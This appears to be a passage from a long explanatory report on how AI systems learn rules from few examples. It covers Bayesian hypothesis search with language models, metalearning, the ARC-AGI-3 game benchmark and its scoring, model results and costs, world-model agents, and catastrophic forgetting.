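Language models make it much easier to find good candidates, because the text they learn from is full of rules that people find natural. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, used one to play the number game. The language model receives the examples and writes up to 100 possible rules in English, such as "numbers ending in 6". It then translates each rule into a Python program, and running the program on every number from 1 to 100 produces a list of the rule's members. Bayes' rule does the rest, with a small allowance, ε, for examples that arrive by mistake. For an example that fits the rule:

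P(example | rule) = (1 − ε) / (number of members) + ε / 100

An example that breaks the rule gets only the second term, so one stray number makes a rule less likely without ruling it out.

With 50 to 100 proposals, this learner closely matched the ratings of Tenenbaum's participants, including ratings that Ellis had not used when adjusting the prior to human judgments. DreamCoder matched the ratings less well, even though it considered 10,000 candidates. When the language model had to propose rules without seeing the examples, the match was poor, because there are too many possible rules to guess without them.

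Ellis also tested the learner on 112 rules that define invented adjectives such as "wudsy". Loo and colleagues later used the same rules with GPT-4. The learner's accuracy was within 3% of people's. A more traditional program search, using 28 building blocks chosen for this experiment, tried about a billion proposals and predicted people's answers slightly less well than the learner did.

Ellis then added two rules that nobody had planned for: shapes of the most common colour in a set, and shapes of the least common colour. Sixteen people learned both quickly. The language-model learner needed two sets of objects for the first rule and four for the second, where people needed three. The traditional search could learn neither, because no combination of its 28 building blocks could express them. English has words for a wide range of ideas, so nobody has to predict which ones a learner will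 need.

Asking a language model directly for its answer can give different results. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1-mini on 255 sets of examples from the number game. After a single example, people accepted some nearby numbers and some that shared a mathematical property with it, but o1-mini rarely accepted any other number. With four examples, it was about as close to the standard Bayesian model as people were. Overall, o1-mini behaved most like a learner that ignores the prior and always picks the smallest rule that fits the examples, which for a single example is that number alone.

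This is weak evidence that language models in general learn less efficiently. The prompt asked for a plain yes or no, o1-mini is an old model, and there is no correct answer after one example. The human figures also combine at least nine people, who may each have had a different rule in mind, whereas ten runs of one model are probably similar. The experiment still shows why a developer might want to add the prior and the averaging explicitly.

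In Ellis's learner, the written rules produce the predictions, so they also show how it reached them. Its top-rated rule can still mislead in two ways. The Python program that makes the predictions might not mean quite the same as the English sentence. The learner also averages the predictions of many rules. After seeing only the number 16, it might give 10 a 55% chance of belonging to the same set, which neither "even numbers" nor "powers of two" would explain alone. A faithful explanation at that stage would have to give both rules and their probabilities.

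### Learning in sequence and choosing questions

Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, adapted this approach to examples that arrive one at a time. Each hypothesis in their system has a description in English and a program in Python. English is good for coming up with hypotheses and judging how natural they are. The description determines the prior, with shorter descriptions counting as more probable. In the number game, each extra word divides the prior probability by about 2.7. The program determines the likelihood, because running it shows exactly what the hypothesis predicts.

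The system keeps a small pool of hypotheses. When each new example arrives, GPT-4 suggests revisions based on the whole pool. The system then scores the old and new hypotheses against all the examples so far, drops low-scoring ones and duplicates high-scoring ones.

The order of the examples affects this system, as it does people. Suppose the examples are 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39. People who see 31 early tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and stick to it, although all the numbers except 31 are multiples of three. If 31 comes near the end, they settle on "multiples of three" and ignore the exception. The system made the same errors because it builds new hypotheses from those already in its pool. The effect of order was stronger in people when they had to memorise three other numbers during the task, and in the system when its pool was cut from 70 hypotheses to 20.

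A harder test used 250 procedures for transforming lists of numbers. The system made only five proposals at each step, but it was better than a specially designed program search that tried 500,000 at predicting which procedures people would find difficult. It was also the best match for the course of people's learning on 70 of the 100 easier procedures.

The system also uses its pool of hypotheses to choose what to ask next. A good question is one whose answer should change the hypotheses' probabilities a lot, as measured by expected information gain. In the number game after 16, asking about 32 would be useless, because 32 fits both rules. Asking about 10 would show which rule is right, and because the two rules are almost equally likely, the expected information gain is 0.99 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for a yes-or-no question. In the full system, a language model suggests several questions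 or experiments, and the system calculates which should be the most informative.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared the system with people playing Zendo, a game in which players build arrangements of coloured shapes and find out whether each one follows a secret rule. After seven arrangements, players judged whether eight new ones followed the rule. The system made a similar pattern of mistakes to people, including more errors on arrangements that followed the rule than on those that broke it. It predicted people's answers better than a Bayesian model designed for the experiment. In a separate shopping task, it asked more informative questions than language models working from prompts alone, and was more likely to find the product a customer wanted.

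A system that learns more like people does not necessarily learn better. In Zendo, giving the system more computation eventually made it less like people, and a developer would have no reason to copy people's trouble with the number 31. Piriyakulkij and colleagues chose GPT-4 over models trained to reason because they considered it closer to how people form quick associations. Their finding that a language model alone fails at some of these tasks is therefore weak evidence about newer models. They leave open whether future models could learn to reason about probabilities in this way without the added procedure.

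Two limits matter more for building a learner. The system cannot learn an idea that its language model has not already learned. It also has no library like DreamCoder's, so a rule it discovers in one task does not help with the next.

### Where the search fails

Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, examined a similar method stage by stage. A language model proposes 64 rules in English, condenses them to eight, writes eight programs for each, and spends up to three rounds revising any that fail. They tested the method on the 100 easier list procedures, giving one more example before each of up to 11 predictions. As examples accumulated, it learned new procedures at about the same pace as people, while GPT-4o writing programs directly from the examples learned fewer.

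The method takes a lot of computation. One task can take 257 calls to the language model, with 64 for proposals, one for the summary and 192 (8 × 8 × 3) for the programs. Proposing good rules was the weakest part. A correct rule appeared among the 64 proposals in only 46.4% of trials. When one did, the odds that the final program would answer the test correctly were about 17 times higher.

The summary then lost 26% of the correct ideas. Skipping it and writing programs for all 64 rules would avoid this loss but raise the maximum number of calls to 1,600.

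The final program answered the test correctly in 62% of trials, more often than the proposals contained a correct rule. In about a fifth of all trials, it gave the right answer although neither the proposals nor the summary had described the procedure correctly. Revising the code had fixed the mistake, but the English description was still wrong. This may overstate the problem, because another language model judged the English rules and could have misjudged some, and a wrong program can get a single test item right by luck. Still, someone who read only the English would sometimes misunderstand what the learner was doing. A developer could have the language model write a new description from the finished program, then check whether someone else can solve new cases using only that description.

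### Learning how to learn

In metalearning, a developer can train a neural network on many small learning problems until it gets good at solving new ones, instead of having it search through rules. *Neural networks that overcome classic challenges through practice* (Irie and Lake, 2024) describes each practice problem, or episode, as a few demonstrations followed by a test. In one episode, "skip" might mean A, "jump" might mean B, and "jump twice" might mean B B. The network then has to work out that "skip twice" means A A.

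In the next episode, the developer gives the words different meanings. Memorising that "skip" means A no longer helps, so the network can only do well by working out the meanings from the demonstrations. After training on many episodes, the network handles each new problem by in-context learning. The same method works for images if the developer provides a few labelled pictures of each kind in each episode and reshuffles the labels between episodes.

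Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used this approach to answer Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's long-standing criticism that neural networks cannot combine familiar parts in new ways as people do. For example, a person who has learned "skip" and "jump twice" can understand "skip twice". Lake and Baroni found that networks can be about as systematic as people if their training gives them practice at this skill. Irie and Lake suggest that earlier networks failed because ordinary training gave them neither an incentive to learn the skill nor practice at it.

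People still have to design the practice episodes, and the network is unlikely to do well on problems very different from those in the episodes. The episodes also count as data used to build the learner.

Metalearning also makes what is learned much harder to put into words. Suppose a network practised on millions of rounds of the number game, with "even numbers" coming up ten times as often as "powers of two". After seeing 16, an ideally trained network would give 10 a 55% chance of also fitting the rule, the same as Bayes' rule gives. But it could do so without representing either rule separately, and its answer would not include a rule that a person could read or correct. A developer could also train it to state rules, but would need to test those statements separately.

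The metalearned network has the advantage of answering immediately, and it can learn things that nobody knows how to put into words. Piriyakulkij and colleagues think the two methods are complementary and that people probably use both. They treat metalearning as a model of fast, intuitive judgments and search as a model of slower, deliberate ones. Ashby's theory makes a similar distinction between implicit and verbal category learning.

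### Finding rules in pictures

The methods that write rules down mostly start from numbers, symbols or tidy descriptions. In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to get program-like explanations from raw observations, without giving the learner any words or ready-made operations. Their system, the Neural Theorizer (NEO), receives pairs of observations from before and after a change and has to explain each change as a sequence of steps.

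NEO begins with a set of symbols that have no meaning. It picks one, and a neural network predicts how the corresponding step would change the scene. It keeps adding symbols until the prediction matches the second observation. Because every explanation uses the same symbols and the same network, training encourages each symbol to stand for one reusable change, such as "move left". NEO also favours shorter explanations. But if this preference is too strong, NEO treats a combination such as "left, then down" as a single step and cannot reuse the parts.

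Baek and colleagues tested whether an explanation worked on a new case. NEO inferred a sequence of steps from one pair of scenes, then applied the same sequence to a different starting scene. In a simple grid world, it trained on a third of the possible combinations of up to three moves. It got 93% of new cases right when the combinations were unfamiliar, and 85% when the sequences were longer, at up to eight moves.

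A comparison system that summarised each change as one list of numbers could reproduce familiar changes 98% of the time, but almost never applied them correctly to a new scene. It had apparently recorded where the object ended up, such as "in the top left corner", instead of how it moved, which doesn't help when the object starts somewhere else.

Long sequences were harder in arithmetic. NEO learned steps equivalent to multiplying by 2, 3, 5 or 7, but had to explain changes such as 73 becoming 273,750, which takes six multiplications. Its first explanation worked on a new number less than 4% of the time. When it generated 1,024 possible explanations and took the most common one, the figure rose to between 52% and 71%, depending on how many combinations it had seen in training. NEO had learned the right steps but often failed to combine them without a search.

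The explanations can be articulated only in a limited sense. Another copy of NEO could use them immediately, because it would share the network that gives the symbols their meaning. A person would first have to watch what each symbol does and name it. That is easy for four directions of movement, but Baek and colleagues warn that the symbols need not correspond to human concepts or to real causes. They have tested NEO only on small artificial problems, so it is not yet known whether people could understand the symbols it would learn from ordinary video.

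### Concepts with no short definition

The main objection to learning by written rules is that many everyday concepts do not seem to have a rule that defines them. Defining a chair as "a seat with four legs and a back" excludes some chairs and includes some sofas, and every revision brings new exceptions. Piriyakulkij and colleagues accept that concepts such as "chair" and "dog walking" are hard to define formally, and that symbolic rules may be the wrong way to represent them. They still consider such rules the best account of how people learn from very little data.

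Averaging many precise rules can produce a gradual boundary, as it did for the examples 16, 23, 19 and 20. A program can also include random variation. Nobody can list every acceptable way to write the letter A, but Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum's drawing programs covered a wide range of handwriting with a few strokes and some allowance for wobble. This works well when the members of a category are produced in the same way. Chairs have less in common, since a carpenter and a plastics factory make them differently.

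Another answer is to keep the rule in ordinary language and let a neural network judge how well each case fits. Ellis mentions this as an alternative to Python, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues used it in the shopping task, where no program could determine whether a shampoo suited a customer's answers. *Categorising images by generating natural language rules* describes a model that similarly proposes English rules for realistic images, checks them against the images, and produces plausible rules for several kinds of visual category. Imitative generalization, a proposal covered in "Designs in which what is learned is written down from the start", also relies on judgments about written hypotheses, but people make those judgments.

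The accuracy of a vague statement can depend almost entirely on what the judge that applies it already knows. "Something made for one person to sit on" is a useful description of a chair for anyone who knows about furniture. "A scan that looks suspicious" is almost useless to a new radiologist, although an expert network could apply it very accurately. To measure how much the words contribute, a researcher could give the same statement to a different judge, such as a person or a separately trained model, and see how far accuracy falls.

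Code can also express some rules that people cannot. People learned the diagonal rule for tilted lines but could not explain it. In code, it takes one short statement: choose A if the length score is greater than the tilt score. A listener with a ruler and a protractor could follow it exactly. For concepts of this kind, a machine that writes its rules as code could do better than the human standard if it has measurements of the right features.

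## Learning an unfamiliar environment by acting in it

In most of the experiments described so far, the learner was given examples. A person playing an unfamiliar video game has to produce their own by pressing buttons and watching what happens. They see the results only of the actions they try, some actions end the game, and they may not have been told what counts as winning. A machine in this position has to decide what to try as well as what to conclude.

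### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs yearly competitions on machine reasoning, released a test of this ability in March 2026. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. AI models learn from their prompt that they are playing a game and should win it, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. In one game, the player has to discover that one key turns a bucket, that another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to copy a pattern in the corner of the screen.

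The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go", so players can rely only on very general expectations, such as that objects persist and collide, or that some of them pursue goals. General assumptions like these also helped Dubey and colleagues' players most.

Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough that a player may finish it by chance, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers ran a program that pressed keys at random for a million steps to make sure it never completed any level after the first.

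### How the score works

The foundation tested nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco, about ten on each game, and let each person try a game only once. It then compares the number of actions an AI system needs on a level with the number people needed:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

If people need 10 actions and the system needs 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. The testers stop a system at five times the human number, here 50 actions, so the lowest score for a finished level is 4%. A system that would need 100 actions gets nothing, rather than the 1% the formula alone would give. Only actions in the game count, so the system can compute for any length of time between them.

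Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. Suppose people need 10 actions on every level, and a system needs 10, 10, 20 and 40 on the first four and does not complete the fifth. Its level scores are 100%, 100%, 25%, 6.25% and zero, and its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0)/15, or 27%.

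At launch, the human figure came from the second-best of about ten first-time players, and no level could score above 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the foundation changed both rules in April. The human figure became the median for the level, and the cap rose to 115% so that a very efficient level could partly make up for a weak one. One reason for the changes was luck, because in at least one level players had to make an uninformed choice that could rule out the shortest solution. If the second-best person took 8 actions and the median person took 12, a system that took 16 would now score 56% instead of 25%. In practice, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

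Other criticisms also apply to the new rules. The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two testers finished each one. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned at the launch that this figure and the models' scores were on different scales. In the foundation's records for the 25 public games, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, and only 2 of 14 finished another. OpenAI estimated from the same records that the average tester would have scored 48%. The median also covers only the people who completed the level.

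Squaring makes a score hard to interpret. A system that finishes every level using three times as many actions as people scores 11%, and so does one that finishes only the first two of five levels using a third more actions than people. The foundation squares the ratio to give little credit to systems that try everything until something works. Counting actions is a sensible way to measure data efficiency because acting is the only way to get new information about the game. But the count leaves out imagined attempts, which Byrnes thought any comparison with people should include.

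### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, no leading model reached 1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and later that month ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for Anthropic's model. The next large gain came in September, when ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra because the foundation was by then testing with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called a provider adapter, uses the memory features the developer designed for its model.

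The table shows scores on games that the foundation keeps private. The November models' standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news account of the foundation's year-end results. The other scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness, though the 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 presumably comes from an adapter.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
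|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

With the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once leading models understood how a game worked, they generally played it about as efficiently as people. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

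Many news reports, including one by the technology site TNW, compared Astra's score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW later pointed out, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, that the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

Some of the rise may come from practice on similar games. The foundation believes that leading models had trained on data from its two earlier tests, on purpose or by accident. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used those tests' code for colours although the prompt had not mentioned it. When Claude Opus 5's score jumped in July, The Decoder noted that Anthropic had not explained the jump, that training aimed at this kind of task was a plausible cause, and that independent tests suggested narrower gains. Simple memorising is unlikely because the private games are designed to differ from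 the public ones. If a developer trained a model on thousands of invented games, that practice would count as part of building the learner. The model would still have learned each new game from very few actions, as would a person who had grown up playing video games.

### Why retained reasoning changes the score

A reasoning model writes out its private reasoning before each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the standard harness deleted this reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time.

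The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the context passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells (64 × 64), so only about 40 fit. A player on move 60 could no longer see the early experiments that had shown what each key did.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarises the older part of the record before the software removes it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that using the same settings for every company keeps the comparison fair.

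These results don't show how much each change contributed. With reasoning set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. A model that does no private reasoning should have little to retain, so better handling of the older record may account for much of the gain. On the standard harness, "none" also scored higher than "low", which reached 17.5%. Perhaps a model without private reasoning does more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

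The adapter comes closer to a fair comparison with people, because the human testers remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next and did not have to rely on written notes. The standard harness instead measures whether a model can write down enough of what it has learned to continue from its notes, which also matters here.

### What the notes contained

The foundation publishes records of models playing, including the reasoning they show. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of these records in May, when both models still scored under 1%. Most often, the models failed because they identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the bucket game, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the bucket by its fourth move and the key that applied the paint by its sixth. It never combined the two into a plan to turn the bucket first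 and then dip it to copy the pattern.

The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and used their actions to test rules from those games. Sometimes they won a level despite misunderstanding the game. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken theory that a click moved its character instantly to another place. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets as before. Finishing a level is therefore weak evidence that a learner has understood the game, and it can even make a wrong theory harder to give up.

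GPT-6 Astra's notes from September look very different. It wrote down the game's rules and the positions of objects in a compressed code that it had made up. In one game, it recorded the lengths of several coloured mechanisms, followed by a plan: "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers after the verbs identify colours, and those after "to" are target lengths. Another note gave the grid position of the button for each operation, and another gave the turn number, the player's position and direction, and the fact that the player was carrying nothing.

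This is relevant to all three properties. Astra learned the rules from fewer actions than most successful people needed, kept and added to them from one level to the next, and wrote at least part of what it knew in symbols. Like the rankers in Han and McClelland's chess experiment, Astra put separate observations into a compact form, and nobody gave it the notation.

Astra wrote its notation for its own use, though a person could learn to read it with the game on screen. To test whether the notes are articulable, a researcher could give them to a second player who had never seen the game and start that player on the next level. The standard harness already runs a limited version of this test, because the model starts each turn without its private reasoning from earlier turns. The test is limited because the reader is another run of the same model and can work out some rules again from the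 recent pictures. With its notes and those pictures, Astra scored 62.7% in this harness.

The highest scores are weaker evidence of what Astra can put into words because, with the adapter, OpenAI's software stores the reasoning between moves in a form that the foundation can't see. Whatever raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9% may have been sentences that anyone could follow, or something harder to interpret. The published notes may therefore not be a full account of what the model knew.

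In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) welcomed the notes as support for his long-standing argument that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and expected problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

### The cost of a game

GPT-6 Astra's run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 in model fees, and its run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098. That is about $340 and $470 for each of the 55 private games in this part of the test. The foundation paid its human testers $115 for a session in which they tried about nine games, or $12.78 a game, plus $5 for each one they finished. The cheaper run therefore cost roughly 20 to 25 times as much per game as a human tester.

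ARC Prize also estimates that a brain running at 20 watts for 90 minutes would use 0.6 cents of electricity per session. Comparing this with a model's full price is unfair because that price also covers hardware, staff and profit.

More reasoning often made a run cheaper. On the standard harness, Astra cost nearly twice as much with no reasoning as with the most. A model that misunderstands a game keeps acting until the testers stop it, and it processes another picture of the grid after each move.

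Using modest hardware can also lower the price considerably. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in the foundation's 2026 competition that used a freely available model on a single graphics card for nine hours, without an internet connection. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, with no training of its weights on the test games. The system tested its ideas in short runs of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. The list of rejected ideas stops the system from testing the same wrong theory again after the original evidence has left its context.

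### Writing down a theory of the game

Well before language models could play these games, some researchers had built agents that learn explicit rules. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis and colleagues (2021) gave their agent, EMPA, a format for theories of a game. A theory lists the kinds of object, how each kind moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and how a player wins or loses. This is close to what Lake and colleagues thought people learn about Frostbite.

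At the start of a game, EMPA may have no evidence about whether touching a yellow square earns a point or kills the player. It makes touching one a goal, plans a route that avoids anything its current theories predict is deadly, and observes the result. It then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of theories that predicted the result and lower the probability of the rest. As its uncertainty about the rules falls, it spends less time on experiments and more on winning. Across 90 simple video games, it learned about as quickly as people, in minutes of play, and what it had learned also worked on new levels.

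EMPA had considerable help. It received a description of the objects on the screen, so it didn't have to find them among the pixels. Its theories were also in the language that the researchers had used to define the games, so the correct theory was always among the candidates. EMPA would have failed on a game with a rule that the language couldn't express, just as the traditional program search in Ellis's experiment failed on two unplanned rules.

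A language model can remove part of this restriction by writing the theory in an ordinary programming language. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent that writes a Python program which takes the current state and an action, and returns the next state and any reward. The program must reproduce everything the agent has seen so far, and it must contain some way of reaching a reward. The second condition makes the agent explore. If it has never earned a reward, it has to invent a theory of how it could, and acting on that theory either succeeds or produces evidence against it.

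The agent can easily check such a program by running it on every past move and comparing each prediction with what happened. If the program predicts that a key turns the bucket clockwise, but the bucket turned counterclockwise on move 12, the agent can identify the rule to repair.

The program also lets a computer plan without using any actions. With five keys, there are 5^10, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences of ten moves. The computer can try them all in the program and then play only the best one in the real game. This helps explain how a system can use fewer actions than people, who can imagine only a few moves ahead.

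Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used the same idea in a harness called Schema. A language model decides which parts of the picture are objects, writes the game's mechanism as a program, tests the program against the record of play and uses it to plan. Schema scored 99% with two of Anthropic's models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3% on the same games without Schema. If a game scored below 80%, the procedure reran it with a stronger or more expensive setting and kept the better result, so these figures come partly from second attempts.

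Models write such programs even when the harness gives them only general tools. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that lets Claude Opus 5 search a log of the game and run code. Opus wrote 734 scripts over the 25 public games. With a similar harness, GPT-6 Astra built a small library of programs for a maze game. It began with one for finding routes, added one for combat and another for moving guards, and wrote a fourth to compare its predictions with the screen.

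All of these results come from the public games, which are easier than the private ones and which harness designers can study. A harness designed around some games may not help on others. In the foundation's early tests, a harness that Duke University researchers had designed around three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one unfamiliar game, but left it at 0% on another. The foundation keeps scores from specialised harnesses off its official leaderboard because some of the intelligence may belong to the harness designers. The competition is better evidence, since entrants couldn't see the private games. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%, according to Faisal.

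### Practising inside a learned simulation

Another kind of agent also learns a model of the game and plans or practises inside it, but stores the model in a neural network's weights. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang et al., 2024) describes one of the most data-efficient of these agents. One part of its network compresses the screen into a list of numbers. A second part uses that list and an action to predict the reward and the list for the next moment. A third estimates which actions are promising and how much reward will follow. Before each move, the agent uses these parts to explore several possible futures, then chooses the action that led to the best ones.

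Training compares the predicted list with the list the network produces from the real next screen, so the network learns how the game works from every move, even one that earns no points. This matters a great deal when rewards are rare.

On a standard set of 26 Atari games, the agent gets 100,000 decisions per game. Each lasts four frames at 60 frames a second, so the total is 1.85 hours of play, about 500 times less than the DQN had in the Frostbite comparison. Researchers put the results on a common scale:

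normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

A score of 1 matches the human reference player. EfficientZero V2's median score was about 1.29. Its mean was higher, at about 2.43, because it scored very high in a few games. By this measure, a network that starts with no knowledge of games can learn from about as much play as a person does, at least in games with frequent rewards and simple goals.

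ARC-AGI-3 gives a learner far less to learn from. People finish many levels in between ten and a few dozen actions, and a system is allowed at most five times as many. A network starting from random weights can hardly begin to learn from so few actions. In a preview competition in 2025, the winning entry trained a small network during play to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58%. It explored more effectively than it would have by choosing actions at random, but *ARC-AGI-3* describes its method as searching widely in the hope of finding a winning combination.

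Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) took the idea of practising inside a model further in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Their system, Dreamer 4, learned to predict video of the building game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. It then practised by reinforcement learning entirely within its own predictions. The researchers tested it in the real game, which it had never played, and it obtained diamonds in some attempts, though fewer than 1%. Obtaining diamonds takes a sequence of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

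Dreamer 4 learns from recordings instead of gathering its own data, so it doesn't have to decide what to try. That is useful for a robot that could break itself, but the agent can learn only what the recordings contain. If nobody in them ever mixed two materials, an agent like EMPA would try the mixture. Dreamer 4's model has to predict the result without an example, and practice inside the model may teach the agent to exploit a wrong prediction.

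### What each kind of model can explain

EMPA's theory and a program written by a language model are both readable by others, and both produce the agent's predictions. A person can find the line that makes guards move every second turn and correct it. Another agent can run the program without having played the game. The goal is also easy to change, because the game's rules don't depend on what the player wants.

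A program may still predict the screen correctly in terms that mean little to a person, and 30 scripts for one game may be accurate but very hard to follow. The English notes beside the code can also be wrong even when the code works, as Parab and colleagues found with rules for lists, so it is safer to check the program itself.

The only way to transfer what EfficientZero V2 has learned is to copy its weights. Its predictions are lists of numbers in an internal encoding learned during training, and its search shows which action scored highest but gives no reason that a player could repeat.

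Dreamer 4 is somewhere in between. Because it predicts video, people can watch its predictions and even play inside it. A learner can get a lot from such a demonstration. But the model contains no explicit rule that mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, though it may reliably predict that a stone one will fail. A viewer has to work out the rule from examples and may remain unsure of it.

The opaque models can learn things that nobody would want to write as a list of rules, such as how water flows, how a character's momentum carries it round a corner, or how a shadow changes. EfficientZero V2 also learns to control simulated robots, where the right action is a set of precise forces and a description in words would help little. A system could use both kinds of model, with a program for the rules of the game and a network for movement, much as a person can explain the rules of tennis but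 practises to learn the serve.

### Beyond one small game

GPT-6 Astra's learning in ARC-AGI-3 lasts for one game. It carries lessons from the first level to the sixth, which is incremental learning, but it starts the next game with the same weights and no notes. The test couldn't show much more than this, because its designers made the games as different as they could. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. A test of lasting learning would need games that share some rules, with weeks between them, and would have to check that the system could still play the old ones. "Carrying lessons forward in written notes" covers systems that save what they learn between tasks.

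The human testers didn't have to show lasting learning or explain anything either. The foundation recorded their actions, so it can compare efficiency in detail, but it has no human notes to compare with Astra's. Chopra's pairs suggest that people could have taught such games quite well, since most of the rules concern shapes, colours and movements that have names.

The games also suit learners that write rules down. Each one runs on a short program, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and every level has a definite end. ARC Prize accepts that this doesn't represent the complexity of the real world and does not treat success on the test as proof of general intelligence. A new employee learning how a firm works gets late, ambiguous feedback, works with colleagues who change their behaviour in response, and may never find out whether a different choice would have been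 better. Replaying past moves could not confirm a program written to describe that job. The designers also made the games turn-based, to test reasoning instead of reflexes. Nothing in them depends on timing or touch, so they leave out most of the skills that people also have trouble putting into words.

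## Updating a model's weights without losing earlier skills

GPT-6 Astra carried what it learned from one level of a game to the next, but it began the next game with the same weights as before. Without written notes, a model can keep a lesson beyond its context only if training puts the lesson into the weights. That training may cause the network to lose skills it already had, and after a great deal of training the network may become unable to learn new ones.

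### Why new training overwrites old skills

A network with two weights is enough to show how old skills disappear. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

output = (first weight × first input) + (second weight × second input)

In task A, both inputs are 1 and the correct answer is 2. Suppose training has set both weights to 1, which gives the right answer. In task B, the first input is 1, the second is 0, and the correct answer is 3. Only the first weight affects this output, so training on task B raises it from 1 to 3 and leaves the second weight unchanged. The network now gets task B right, but its answer to task A has changed from 2 to 4.

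The network could have learned both tasks, since weights of 3 and −1 give 2 on task A and 3 on task B. Training on task B alone can't find this solution, because the second weight doesn't affect the loss on task B.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse the same problem in terms of probabilities. Suppose a model divides its answers between an old behaviour and a new one, and s is the old behaviour's share. If the training data contain only the new behaviour, the part of the loss that depends on the share is:

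loss = −log(1 − s)

If the old behaviour keeps a share of one half, it adds 0.69 to the loss. A share of one tenth adds 0.11, and only a share of zero adds nothing. Training therefore pushes the share towards zero, even if the model can still perform the old behaviour perfectly. The model can also forget by continuing to produce the old behaviour, but less accurately.

### Replaying old examples

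The simplest remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. If the two-weight network alternates between tasks A and B, its weights move towards 3 and −1. In Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's model, if a tenth of the training data is old examples, the best share for the old behaviour rises from zero to a tenth. A real language model could do better than this, because the prompt usually shows which task is required.

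An influential theory holds that the brain also mixes old and new experience, using a fast memory system and a slow one. Andrew Lampinen explains in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) that the hippocampus can store an experience quickly. The cortex then learns it gradually, interleaved with other experiences, so the new memory damages old ones less. The idea influenced machine learning, and the DQN that played Frostbite also trained on stored experience.

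Replay requires more training as tasks accumulate. If a network has learned 100 tasks and practises each as much as the new one, only about 1% of its training goes to the new task. With language models, the original training data are enormous and often not public. Wolfe's *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* describes two ways round this: keeping only the most informative examples, or training another model to generate imitations of the old data. Privacy rules may also prevent a company from keeping the original data.

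### Protecting important weights

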